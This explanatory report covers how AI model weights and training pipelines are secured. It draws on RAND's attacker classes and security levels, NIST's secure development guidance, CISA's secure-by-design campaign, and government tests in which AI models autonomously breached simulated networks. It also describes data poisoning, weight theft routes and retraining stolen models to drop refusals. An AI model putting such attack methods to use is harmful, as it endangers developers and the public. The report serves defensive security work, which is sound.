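# Secure-by-design engineering for AI model weights and training pipelines

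## Model weights, training pipelines and the idea of secure by design

A large AI model, such as those behind chat assistants and coding agents, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that the model learns in training. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has those files and the code to run them can use the model without going through the company that made it. The training pipeline is everything used to turn raw data into a released model: data collection and filtering, training code, clusters of machines, later rounds of adjustment, tests and release.

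A thief wants the weights, but a saboteur may care more about the training pipeline, because changing what goes into it changes the model that comes out. Software companies and defence contractors have dealt with stolen designs and doctored code for decades. One approach, called "secure by design", is to build security into a system's architecture and development from the start, so that it does not depend on later additions or on users' care. It isn't obvious how much of this carries over to AI. Weights are a far larger secret than a password, thousands of machines may have to read them all day, and nobody can detect tampering by looking through a trillion numbers.

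### One model, from raw data to users

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, divides an AI data centre into four zones: storage, computing, an access zone that connects the centre to the outside world, and a management zone from which administrators configure and monitor the rest. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights would pass through all four.

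The training pipeline begins with stored text, code, images and video. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, notes in its study of weight theft that developers often scrape this material from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. Software then filters the material and cuts it into tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. A thief at this stage could take private or licensed data, or the filtering recipe, which may be worth more than the raw text because a rival can scrape the public web too. Sabotage is easier than theft because it may not require a break-in. Changing a web page before the developer's crawler reaches it can be enough to plant data that shifts the model's behaviour, an attack known as data poisoning.

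Training happens in the computing zone. The weights start as random values. Specialised chips, called accelerators, run the data through the model, measure how badly it predicts each next token, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks. Tens of thousands of accelerators may share the job, exchanging adjustments over a fast network and keeping the current weights in their own memory. An intruder here could steal the weights, the training code or the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is small enough for a departing engineer to remember. Tampering could start in the training code or in any of the layers beneath it, such as the chip drivers, the deep-learning libraries or the software that schedules jobs.

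Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a run of several weeks. So the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, often together with the optimizer's state (the values that the training algorithm tracks for each weight). A long run therefore leaves a series of nearly finished models in storage. A late checkpoint is worth almost as much to a thief as the final model, and with the optimizer's state the thief can continue training it. If someone replaces a checkpoint with an altered one just before a restart, the developer continues training the altered model at its own expense.

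The model produced by this long first phase predicts text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning fixes that with much smaller, more carefully made datasets of worked examples, ratings of good and bad answers, and cases where the model should refuse. These datasets are expensive to produce and easy to copy. A thief might also prefer the model from before fine-tuning, which has not yet learned to refuse anything. Because the datasets are small, each example has more influence on the model, so a saboteur may need to change fewer of them.

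Next, the developer evaluates the model's abilities and dangers. A rival who steals the test questions can train on the answers, and stolen results may list ways to break the model. An attacker could also alter the scores, or swap the model file after the test so that the released model is not the one that was evaluated.

Finally, the weights go to the servers that answer users, in as many copies as demand requires. A gateway in the access zone receives requests, filters them, limits their rate and passes them to a server. At this stage, as at earlier ones, an intruder could steal the weights. They could also steal the logs of what users have typed, or change the filters, the weights on a particular server, or the outside documents that some models look up while composing an answer. This step has to be reachable from the internet so that customers can use the model, whereas most of the earlier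 steps could in principle run in isolation from it.

### Why one file holds so much of the value

The size of the weights is simple arithmetic:

10¹² weights × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes

A model with a trillion weights stored at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The size depends on the number format. Guo and Tomlinson describe a shift in AI data centres from the 32-bit and 64-bit numbers of scientific computing to 16 bits and increasingly to 8, which would reduce the same model to 1 terabyte. RAND considers the size of frontier models (the most capable of their time) helpful to defenders, since a very large file is harder to move unnoticed, and expected the models to keep growing. Smaller number formats reduce that advantage. A full training checkpoint is larger than the weights alone. One common arrangement stores a 32-bit master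 copy of every weight and two 32-bit running averages alongside the 16-bit weights, for a total of 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes. A thief who only wants to run the model needs just the 2 terabytes of 16-bit weights.

RAND argues that the weights are valuable because all the costly inputs to a model end up in them. Anyone who wants to reproduce a model without the file needs the data, the algorithmic tricks and the computing power, and RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody who has the file needs only the architecture, which they may be able to work out from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under $0.005 per thousand tokens. (RAND also gives this as $0.0065 per word, which must be a slip for per thousand words.) At that price, GPT-4's training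 bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These are second-hand estimates for models that are now old, and a thief would need several accelerators working together to run our imaginary model, because 2 terabytes will not fit in the memory of any single one. But cloud companies rent accelerators by the hour, and making a model costs so much more than running a stolen one that errors in the estimates hardly matter.

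The thief's copy also runs without the gateway, so nobody filters or logs the requests, and the thief can retrain the model to drop its refusals. The developer can't revoke leaked weights the way a company can cancel a leaked password, so they keep working for whoever has them. RAND cites press reports of leaks involving a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024, and counts at least one as the permanent leak of a leading model of the day.

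### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort harms like these into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people and programs with permission can read something, and a stolen checkpoint breaches it. Integrity means that nobody has changed something without permission, and poisoned training data breaches it even if nothing is stolen. Availability means that a system works when legitimate users need it. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of attackers who flood a model with inputs designed to take as much computation as possible, until the service slows or stops. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, already distinguished unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification and unauthorized denial of use.

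Confidentiality, integrity and availability can conflict. Every backup checkpoint improves availability but is another copy to steal. RAND notes that customers expect a model to be online at all times, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. Much of the writing on weight security covers only confidentiality. RAND, for example, deliberately left integrity and availability out of its study, so a developer could follow all of its recommendations and still know little about whether someone had altered the model.

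### What "secure by design" means

The phrase "secure by design" owes much of its current popularity to *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US and abroad issued in April 2023 and expanded that October. Under the guide's definition, a product is secure by design if its makers build it in a way that "reasonably protects" against attackers gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. The guide sets out three principles for manufacturers. They should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, judging themselves by whether customers get hacked rather than by how much effort they have made. They should be transparent about their flaws and their record. Their top executives should lead the work, because only they can put security ahead of features and launch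 dates.

In practice this often means removing a whole class of flaw rather than patching one instance after another. CISA gives the example of a manufacturer that fixes one place where its program accepts dangerous input, and attackers then find other paths through the code without the fix. The better course is to rebuild the code so that no path accepts such input.

Secure by default is a narrower idea, which CISA treats as part of secure by design. It means that the product is safe out of the box, at no extra charge, and that the customer has to act deliberately to make it less safe. The opposite of both is security "bolted on" afterwards. For model weights, secure by design might mean that researchers can run experiments on a model only through an interface that never gives them the file. Secure by default might mean that every new storage folder for checkpoints starts out private and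 encrypted. Security would be bolted on if all the engineers could read the weights and the company then bought software to watch for suspicious downloads. The monitoring may well be worth having, but the company would be relying on it to catch every theft that the design permits.

CISA's principles address who should be responsible, but Saltzer and Schroeder's eight rules are still the better guide to what a secure design looks like. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarize them, and four matter most here. Least privilege gives each person and program only the powers needed for the job, so an engineer who tunes the data filter cannot read checkpoints. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless someone has granted it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* likens this to a shop's emergency exit, which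 outsiders can't enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency. Economy of mechanism keeps the design as small and simple as possible so that people can test it more thoroughly. Complete mediation checks every access to every object.

Least privilege and fail-safe defaults carry over to AI without much trouble. Economy of mechanism and complete mediation are harder to apply. The software on a training cluster is very large and complex, so economy of mechanism can apply only to some small part of the system that guards the weights. Complete mediation would require a permission check every time the weights are read, but accelerators often have to reload the weights from memory to produce each token, and checking every read would bring the work to a halt. The check therefore has to happen when a person or a job asks for the file. Anyone or anything that passes it then has access to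 all the weights, so security depends heavily on how many programs developers let through and how far they can trust them.

### CISA's programme in 2026

CISA's Secure by Design campaign continues, though it is weaker. By April 2025 about 300 firms had signed its voluntary pledge, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). That month the two officials who led the campaign, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left the government. CISA's acting director told MeriTalk that the agency's approach would evolve but its commitment would not change. CISA's December 2025 bulletin, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, still lists Secure by Design among the agency's initiatives.

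The campaign then lost its strongest means of putting pressure on vendors. Under President Biden, the government had required its software vendors to vouch for their development practices, which Cybersecurity Dive describes as part of a strategy to use federal purchasing power to improve security. The White House budget office withdrew the standard requirement on 23 January 2026, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) explains. The government now relies mostly on advice. In August 2026 CISA published a review of known vulnerabilities that again urged manufacturers to eliminate whole classes of flaw. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) criticises the agency for never asking why years of voluntary pledges have underdelivered. According to the review, 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws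 belong to types that have ranked among the most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. That is discouraging, but much of the affected code must predate the pledge, so the figure can't show whether the pledge worked.

In October, CISA issued a four-year strategy while still recovering from heavy staff cuts (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). Two weeks later, Zabierek and Lord, the former leaders of the secure-by-design campaign, took the idea outside government by announcing a nonprofit that will measure software security and press for better incentives (2026, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*).

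### Does the definition fit a stolen model?

CISA wrote that its three principles apply to all AI systems, though some of the practices may need modification. This seems right for tampering, since a company that sells a model with a hidden flaw has sold a defective product, much as if it had shipped bad code. CISA also tells manufacturers to protect their development environments against attackers who want to manipulate a product before release, and says such attacks have already happened.

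Weight theft fits CISA's approach much less well, because CISA wants to fix a situation in which the manufacturer saves money while the customer gets hacked. When somebody steals a model's weights, the customer may notice nothing, because the service runs as before. The developer loses an investment, and people who never dealt with the developer may be harmed by whatever the thief does with the model. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* asks companies to phase out default passwords and reduce classes of vulnerability in their products, but an AI developer could do all of that and still keep its own weights on a badly guarded server. CISA also hopes that buyers will push vendors to improve by asking them hard questions, but buyers have little reason to pay more for a protection that benefits strangers.

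An ordinary software company can often leave its customers to bear the cost of a breach, but an AI developer whose weights are stolen loses its own property, so it has an incentive to protect them even without a secure-by-design campaign. That incentive is limited by what the model is worth to the company, and RAND's case for stronger security is based on the possibility that the harm to the public could be much larger.

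The first principle still applies if we change whose outcome the developer is responsible for. Its rationale, that responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, applies fully to harm done by someone who steals weights, since the victims can do nothing and the developer can do a lot. Leadership from the top applies unchanged, because access rules slow research down and only executives can decide to accept that. Transparency is harder to apply. RAND accepts that developers can't responsibly publish everything about their defences, but worries that a security team that answers to nobody outside may misjudge a risk that others bear. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of open design, a system's safety should not depend on keeping its design secret, which suggests that developers could publish more than they might like to.

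AI companies seem to have made a similar selection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from an industry body of leading developers, draws "loosely" on secure by design and takes mainly the older material: least privilege, several layers of defence, sensitive operations that need two administrators, and encrypted weights. It has no heading on ownership of customers' outcomes. Because the brief is a list of recommendations, it is evidence of what the companies consider good practice but only weak evidence of what they do.

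The word "reasonably" in CISA's definition causes more difficulty than the missing third parties. In the guide, CISA asks manufacturers to defend against prevalent threats, and its August 2026 review found that the typical intruder of recent years was an opportunistic criminal scanning the internet for known vulnerabilities. RAND thinks developers protecting weights must also consider a high-priority operation by a nation-state. A design that is reasonable against opportunistic criminals may do very little to stop such an operation.

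## Attackers and the five security levels

Whether a design is reasonable depends on who will attack it. RAND's 2024 study of weight theft, *Securing AI Model Weights*, therefore begins with a scale of five classes of attacker and matches each to a level of protection, SL1 to SL5. The scale has since come into wider use, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five classes to the theft of know-how.

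### Five classes of attacker

The classes are called OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity". Each is an upper limit on what one operation can draw on.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
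| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including spies and people who can break into buildings | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications |
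| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The OC categories classify operations, so one organisation can appear in several. A skilled hacker group that attacks targets at random counts as OC1 or OC2. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

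The budgets also suggest who would have a reason to attack. A $10 million operation is cheap compared with the training costs it avoids, which Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, puts at hundreds of millions of dollars or more in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. A $1 billion operation would have cost several times 2024 training costs, so a government would need a reason beyond saving money, such as military advantage.

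### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack routes in nine groups. It included a route if there was evidence that somebody had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

Many of the routes are ordinary hacking. Attackers can run unauthorized code, usually by exploiting a software flaw. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in a media program that the vendor had patched more than two years earlier. Attackers can also steal credentials. In 2022 an attacker got into Uber, and past its multifactor login, by deceiving an employee. Others undermine the access control system itself. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites, issued false certificates and exposed the Google accounts of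 hundreds of thousands of Iranians. Attackers can also bypass the defences altogether. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, the size of 19 copies of a 2-terabyte model, through an access token with overly broad permissions.

The AI-specific group includes copying a model by querying it, and researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models through normal customer access. Another group covers ways into networks and data that should be out of reach. The security firm ESET counted 17 malware frameworks, all suspected to be the work of states, that used USB devices to enter networks with no internet connection. Physical intrusion is also a group. In London, people posing as overnight janitors installed devices that recorded keystrokes at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. The supply chain group includes the attack on the retailer Target, in which thieves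 reached customer data through the company's heating and ventilation contractor. The last group is human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion, or getting an agent hired.

The precedents are good evidence that the routes work, but almost all come from ordinary computing, where the stolen data was often small. They are weaker evidence that an attacker could steal terabytes. Many experts think an attacker could not leak a whole model through a channel such as a machine's radio emissions, because the data would flow too slowly. RAND responds that the attacker may need only the decryption key, which is tiny.

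### Scoring the attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts to decide which attackers could use which routes, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and 6 government national security staff. The experts scored routes from 1 to 5, raised objections to the tentative results, and debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the routes. The published scores are a rough "center of mass" of their opinions, except that RAND rejected any claim that a class of attacker could not use a route when recorded cases showed that it had.

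Each point on the scale covers 20 percentage points. A 1 means up to a 20% chance that a single operation succeeds, and a 5 means more than 80%. The imagined victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection. Success means that the attack brings the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. Here are seven of the 38 rows:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
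| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Extra, less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extracting the weights through queries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor has not yet found or fixed, so keeping software up to date doesn't protect against it. RAND reports market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million each. An OC1 attacker can't afford the cheapest and is unlikely to find one in a few days, which fits its score of 1 for individual zero-days. An OC2 attacker could spend its entire budget on the cheapest one, or search for one for several weeks, and scores 2. An OC3 syndicate can buy several mid-priced flaws and has ten professionals to look for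 more, so it scores 4.

OC4 and OC5 both score 5. Prices hardly matter at these levels, because a state can use flaws it found or bought for earlier operations. Such flaws often stay usable for a long time. In an older RAND study, the median time between an exploit developer discovering a zero-day and an outsider detecting it was five years.

The scale stops at 5, which hides the difference between the two state classes, as in the row for zero-days at scale. RAND notes that Chinese law requires people who find flaws to tell the state before the vendor, and infers that the government sees most flaws reported from China before anyone patches them. A developer can plan for an intruder with two zero-days by adding layers of defence and intrusion-detection software, but an intruder with fifty may be able to defeat both.

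To turn scores into levels, RAND puts a defence in the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the route that the defence blocks. Defences against individual zero-days should therefore start at SL2. In the description of the levels, though, SL3 is where developers must begin to assume that attackers have zero-days. The authors say they adjusted the levels in discussion with experts and did not follow a strict formula, so this isn't exactly a mistake, but it does mean that nobody can recompute the levels from the table. (Counting is a problem too. The text mentions eight routes that only the state classes can use, a summary figure says "about a dozen", and the table has nine.)

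### What each level promises

SL1 should stop amateurs, and a company meets much of it by using a reputable cloud provider, multifactor login and access logs. SL2 should stop most professional opportunists. It requires applying standard good practice everywhere and keeping the weights on servers and off laptops. It doesn't cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

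SL3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need a second person's approval. There are two independent layers of security. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. It has four layers, and the developer no longer relies on software alone for anything critical, so hardware limits how fast data can leave. SL5 is meant to defend against top-priority state operations. It has eight layers, and weights that are not serving users are kept on a network with no outside connection. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", though RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a design for purpose-built SL5 sites that run trained models but do not train them.

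The definitions offer weaker assurance at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateur attempts, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations, so a developer could meet the SL5 definition and still lose its weights to a determined state.

RAND gives amateurs a 40–60% chance of succeeding with social engineering against a company at SL1, the lowest level, which is supposed to stop them. This must be because social engineering is only one step in a theft. If a theft takes three separate steps, each with even odds, an amateur completes it one time in eight. Those odds are fairly reassuring against one amateur, but if a thousand try, it is much more likely that at least one will succeed.

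### Is it enough to stop a named attacker?

A developer could use the levels to work out who would want to steal a particular model, build to the level for that class of attacker, and argue that the design is adequate because it stops them. RAND is more cautious and calls its lists of measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". But the argument matters in practice because, as RAND also notes, AI companies' own safety policies often define their levels by which attackers a model should withstand.

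The argument depends on attackers with more money and staff being more capable. If they aren't, attackers can't be ranked on one scale, and a defence against OC3 might not stop OC2. RAND acknowledges that the single scale is a simplification, and some of its own cases fit it badly. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, breached Microsoft, Nvidia and Okta. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget, and is in OC3 with crime syndicates only because defending against the two costs about the same. RAND also mostly assumes that a state attacker is foreign and works in secret. A developer whose own government is willing to raid it has a much harder problem, even if the raid is small.

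I think the ranking still works as a rough guide despite these cases, since a state can also hire teenagers and recruit insiders. But the budgets in the ranking are a poor guide to how often attacks will happen, because a state pays far less for one more operation than for building the capability behind it.

Under this argument, a defence is also only as strong as its least protected route. This seems right when an attacker needs only one of the routes. If a developer has excellent encryption but has forgotten a checkpoint on an old server, the model is unprotected, and better encryption won't help. RAND similarly says that spending on one group of routes does not make up for gaps in another.

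Within a single route, however, layers change the sum. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through each layer and the layers are truly independent, the chance of getting through all of them is:

two layers: 0.2² = 4%

four layers: 0.2⁴ = 0.16%

eight layers: 0.2⁸ ≈ 0.0003%

Few people would believe the last figure for an OC5 operation, because layers share administrators, suppliers and chips. One bribed administrator may open five layers at once, so the protection depends on how independent the layers are, which is much harder to check than their number.

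The weakest assumption is that experts can estimate feasibility. They largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 and about ordinary hacking, but disagreed about the state attacker classes and about physical, supply-chain and human attack routes. Their opinions on extracting weights through queries ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible", and a middling score for OC5 hides this disagreement. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

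More interviews might not settle this, because people who know about secret state operations mostly can't share the details. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based on public cases will be too low.

The experts' scores are also limited to attacks on a company at SL1. They help show which defences a developer needs, but the adequacy argument depends on how often an OC3 attacker would still succeed once all the SL3 defences were in place, and the table has no figure for that.

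### The objection from compliance

A more hostile critic would say that the levels measure the wrong thing. Each level is a list of policies, and an auditor can check whether a company follows them, but a company can follow a wrong policy perfectly. Lists also encourage substitution, because when a real safeguard costs too much, organisations tend to adopt something weaker and declare it equivalent. There is a hint of this in the SL5 list, which includes a "completely isolated network" and then strict limits on that network's external connections. On this view, no list would protect a file in daily use against a state that had made stealing it a top priority, and a label like SL5 would mainly produce false confidence.

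In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most leading developers were somewhere around SL2 or SL3. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of around 40 people from across the industry who want US developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. She treats SL5 as a goal to invest towards, and wants governments to reward progress with cheaper power or lighter building rules. Even if the effort falls short, she says, it can make attacks much more expensive.

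This is a good argument for having levels at all. Without a common scale, one company's "strong security" might mean SL2 and another's SL4, and RAND designed the levels largely to prevent that confusion. Making theft harder is worthwhile even if some state will still manage it, because most attackers will be stopped.

But if the levels only guide spending, reaching SL4 does not show that a developer's security is adequate for a model whose theft would be a disaster. The developer would have to show that by other means, such as hiring skilled people to try to steal the weights, which RAND also asks for from SL3 upwards.

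### When the attacker is an AI

On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published results that cast much more doubt on the link between money and capability than teenage attackers do. The institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has AI models attack them. In April it had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier range, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

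The new range, Zero Energy, was meant to last. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path built in for models to find, so a model had to discover a way in that the designers had not intended. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

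| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. On RAND's scale these are amateur resources. An OC1 budget of $1,000 would pay for nearly six median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, which would finish within OC1's time limit.

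The conditions favored the attacker, however. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An OC1 attacker begins with no access, and a developer at SL2 or above should have people who respond to alarms. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with these models. Nobody has rated Zero Energy on RAND's scale, so the test can't show that an AI defeats SL2 or SL3. The test also covers only digital routes and leaves out physical access, which an AI model might gain by hiring a person, such as a janitor.

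The missing safeguards are less reassuring for weight theft, because a thief can run a stolen model without safeguards too. Attackers could then use that model to help steal more weights.

Tests on real software support the same conclusion. Irregular, a security firm led by one of the RAND co-authors, tested whether models could discover zero-days in real software and hardware (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and, oddly, 39% of the hard ones, roughly two to four times the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the "elite" category. An amateur with unrestricted use of such a model would surely deserve a higher score than the 1 that RAND's experts gave in 2024. The experts' table marks seven routes as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering and all the AI-specific routes, but not zero-days.

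RAND's classes still apply to attackers who use AI. RAND defines OC3 as operations comparable to those of ten experienced professionals, and says that this definition overrides the label, so an amateur whose AI model does the work of ten professionals is an OC3 attacker. But this makes it harder for a developer to infer attackers' classes from who might want its weights. If that inference fails, there may be far more OC3 operations than there are crime syndicates, and a defence that stops 95% of those operations could fail within weeks.

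How soon this happens depends on who can get such models without safeguards. Models with published weights are the obvious source. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that they trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, and a later evaluation found a narrower gap. The institute warns that these results don't predict whether models with published weights will match the leading models' most recent jumps. If they do so at a similar pace, a developer choosing a level today should assume that by late 2027 an amateur will be able to attack its network at least as well as GPT-6.2 Astra attacked Zero Energy.

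## Secure software development rules applied to models

Many of the attack routes on RAND's list begin with an ordinary software flaw, and AI models are getting better at finding such flaws. The standard US guide to producing fewer of them is NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a catalogue of practices for all kinds of software. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024; SP 800-218A) extends the catalogue to AI models. This supplement is voluntary, but it is probably the closest thing US developers have to an official rulebook for the training pipeline.

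### Four groups of practices

NIST's overview page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, lists four groups of practices. "Prepare the organization" (PO) covers work done before anyone writes code, such as setting security requirements, training staff, choosing tools and securing programmers' machines. "Protect the software" (PS) means guarding code against theft and tampering, and archiving each release. "Produce well-secured software" (PW) includes thinking through likely attacks, reviewing and testing the code, and choosing safe default settings. "Respond to vulnerabilities" (RV) means finding flaws that remain after release, fixing them, and tracing their causes so they don't recur.

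Each practice consists of numbered tasks, so PS.1.1 is the first task of the first practice in the "protect" group. The tasks describe outcomes and leave the method open, and NIST says the SSDF isn't meant as a checklist. PS.1.1, for example, requires that only authorized people and tools can access the code, but each company chooses how to achieve this. The same tasks can therefore serve both a bank and an AI developer, but two companies that follow them can end up with very different security.

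The case for these practices rests mostly on expert agreement. NIST compiled them from established industry guides, and *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) credits a workshop and more than 150 position papers for the 2022 edition. NIST says the practices "should help" to reduce vulnerabilities but does not quantify the reduction.

### What SP 800-218A adds

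Booth and colleagues label each addition R for a recommendation, C for something to consider, or N for a note. Some of the strongest protections are labeled C rather than R.

The main tasks for weights are PS.1.1 and PS.1.3, both high priority. Under PS.1.1, developers should store weights as carefully as source code and permit only indirect access to them, which could mean an interface that returns the model's answers but not the file. Preventing all human access is listed as a consideration (C). Developers should also store reward models, which score answers during fine-tuning, apart from the main model, presumably so that one break-in doesn't expose both.

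PS.1.3 covers theft of the weights and changes to them. Developers should keep weights separate from training data, monitor them continuously, and add further measures in proportion to the risk. Examples include encryption, air-gapped environments (with no outside network connection) and multi-party authorization, which prevents anyone from carrying out a sensitive action alone. The supplement doesn't specify which models need an air gap, for example, so two developers with equally dangerous models could choose very different measures and both claim to comply. RAND's levels are more useful here because they tie particular measures to particular attackers.

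PS.1.2, a new task, gives training data similar protection. Developers should monitor the data for changes and, if it is not public, for leaks. Keeping a copy for later reference is only a consideration (C), but the copy is very useful when a developer has to find out why a model misbehaves.

Another new practice, PW.3, covers checking data before use. Under PW.3.1, developers should analyse data for signs of poisoning, bias and tampering. Suggested methods include filtering, anomaly detection and manual review of samples. Under PW.3.2, they should track where the data came from and document which data has no known origin. A model trained on the public web could have a very large amount of such data. Documenting it is useful in an investigation but doesn't make it safe to train on. Under PW.3.3, developers should add adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to fool the model, to the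 training and test data so that the model learns to resist them.

PO.5.1 covers the separation of development environments. An intruder who breaks into the data-filtering system should not be able to reach the weights from there. Full separation is impossible, though, because training has to read the filtered data and evaluation has to run the trained model. Each boundary must therefore allow some access, and much of the security depends on how little it allows. The supplement lists separation as a consideration (C), "to the extent feasible". It lists least privilege for every pipeline, monitoring of training activity and a continuous search for plain-text passwords as recommendations (R).

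A larger gap is that SP 800-218A covers only development. Deployment and operation are out of scope, so it offers little guidance on securing the servers that run the model for users. A company could follow every recommendation and still have its model weights stolen from those servers.

### The revision and the overlays

The current final version of the SSDF is 1.1, which NIST published in February 2022. NIST released draft version 1.2 on 17 December 2025 in response to an executive order and took comments until 30 January 2026. The draft adds two practices, continuous improvement of security processes (PO.6) and robust, reliable software updates (PS.4). NIST planned to publish the final text by 31 March 2026, according to its slides about the draft, but its overview page still listed version 1.1 as final after an update on 13 April.

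NIST is also working on AI overlays for SP 800-53, a much larger catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls, changing them or filling in their blanks. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain actions and lets each organisation decide which ones. An overlay for AI developers could fill that blank with "copying model weights".

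The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It is now called COSIS because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays: one for generative models, one for predictive models, two for AI agents and one for developers.

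Progress has been slow. The newest text, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), is an annotated outline from January that covers predictive AI, including systems that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The overlay for developers would matter most for weights. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* describes a plan, "resources pending", to map the SP 800-53 controls onto SP 800-218A, the July 2024 supplement. For now, developers who want official guidance on training frontier models still have to use that supplement.

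### Which practices carry over

The practices for securing ordinary code apply almost unchanged to training code. Threat modelling (PW.1.1) means working out what attackers might want, how they could reach it and what would stop them. The process is the same for AI, but Booth and colleagues add stolen weights, poisoned data and misconfigured data pipelines to the list of threats, and refer developers to a NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST (2026) released a new draft of that taxonomy in November, this time focusing on attacks against AI agents.

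Code review also applies to model development. A colleague reading a data filter can notice that it skips a folder. The supplement does not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code, because developers should check all of it.

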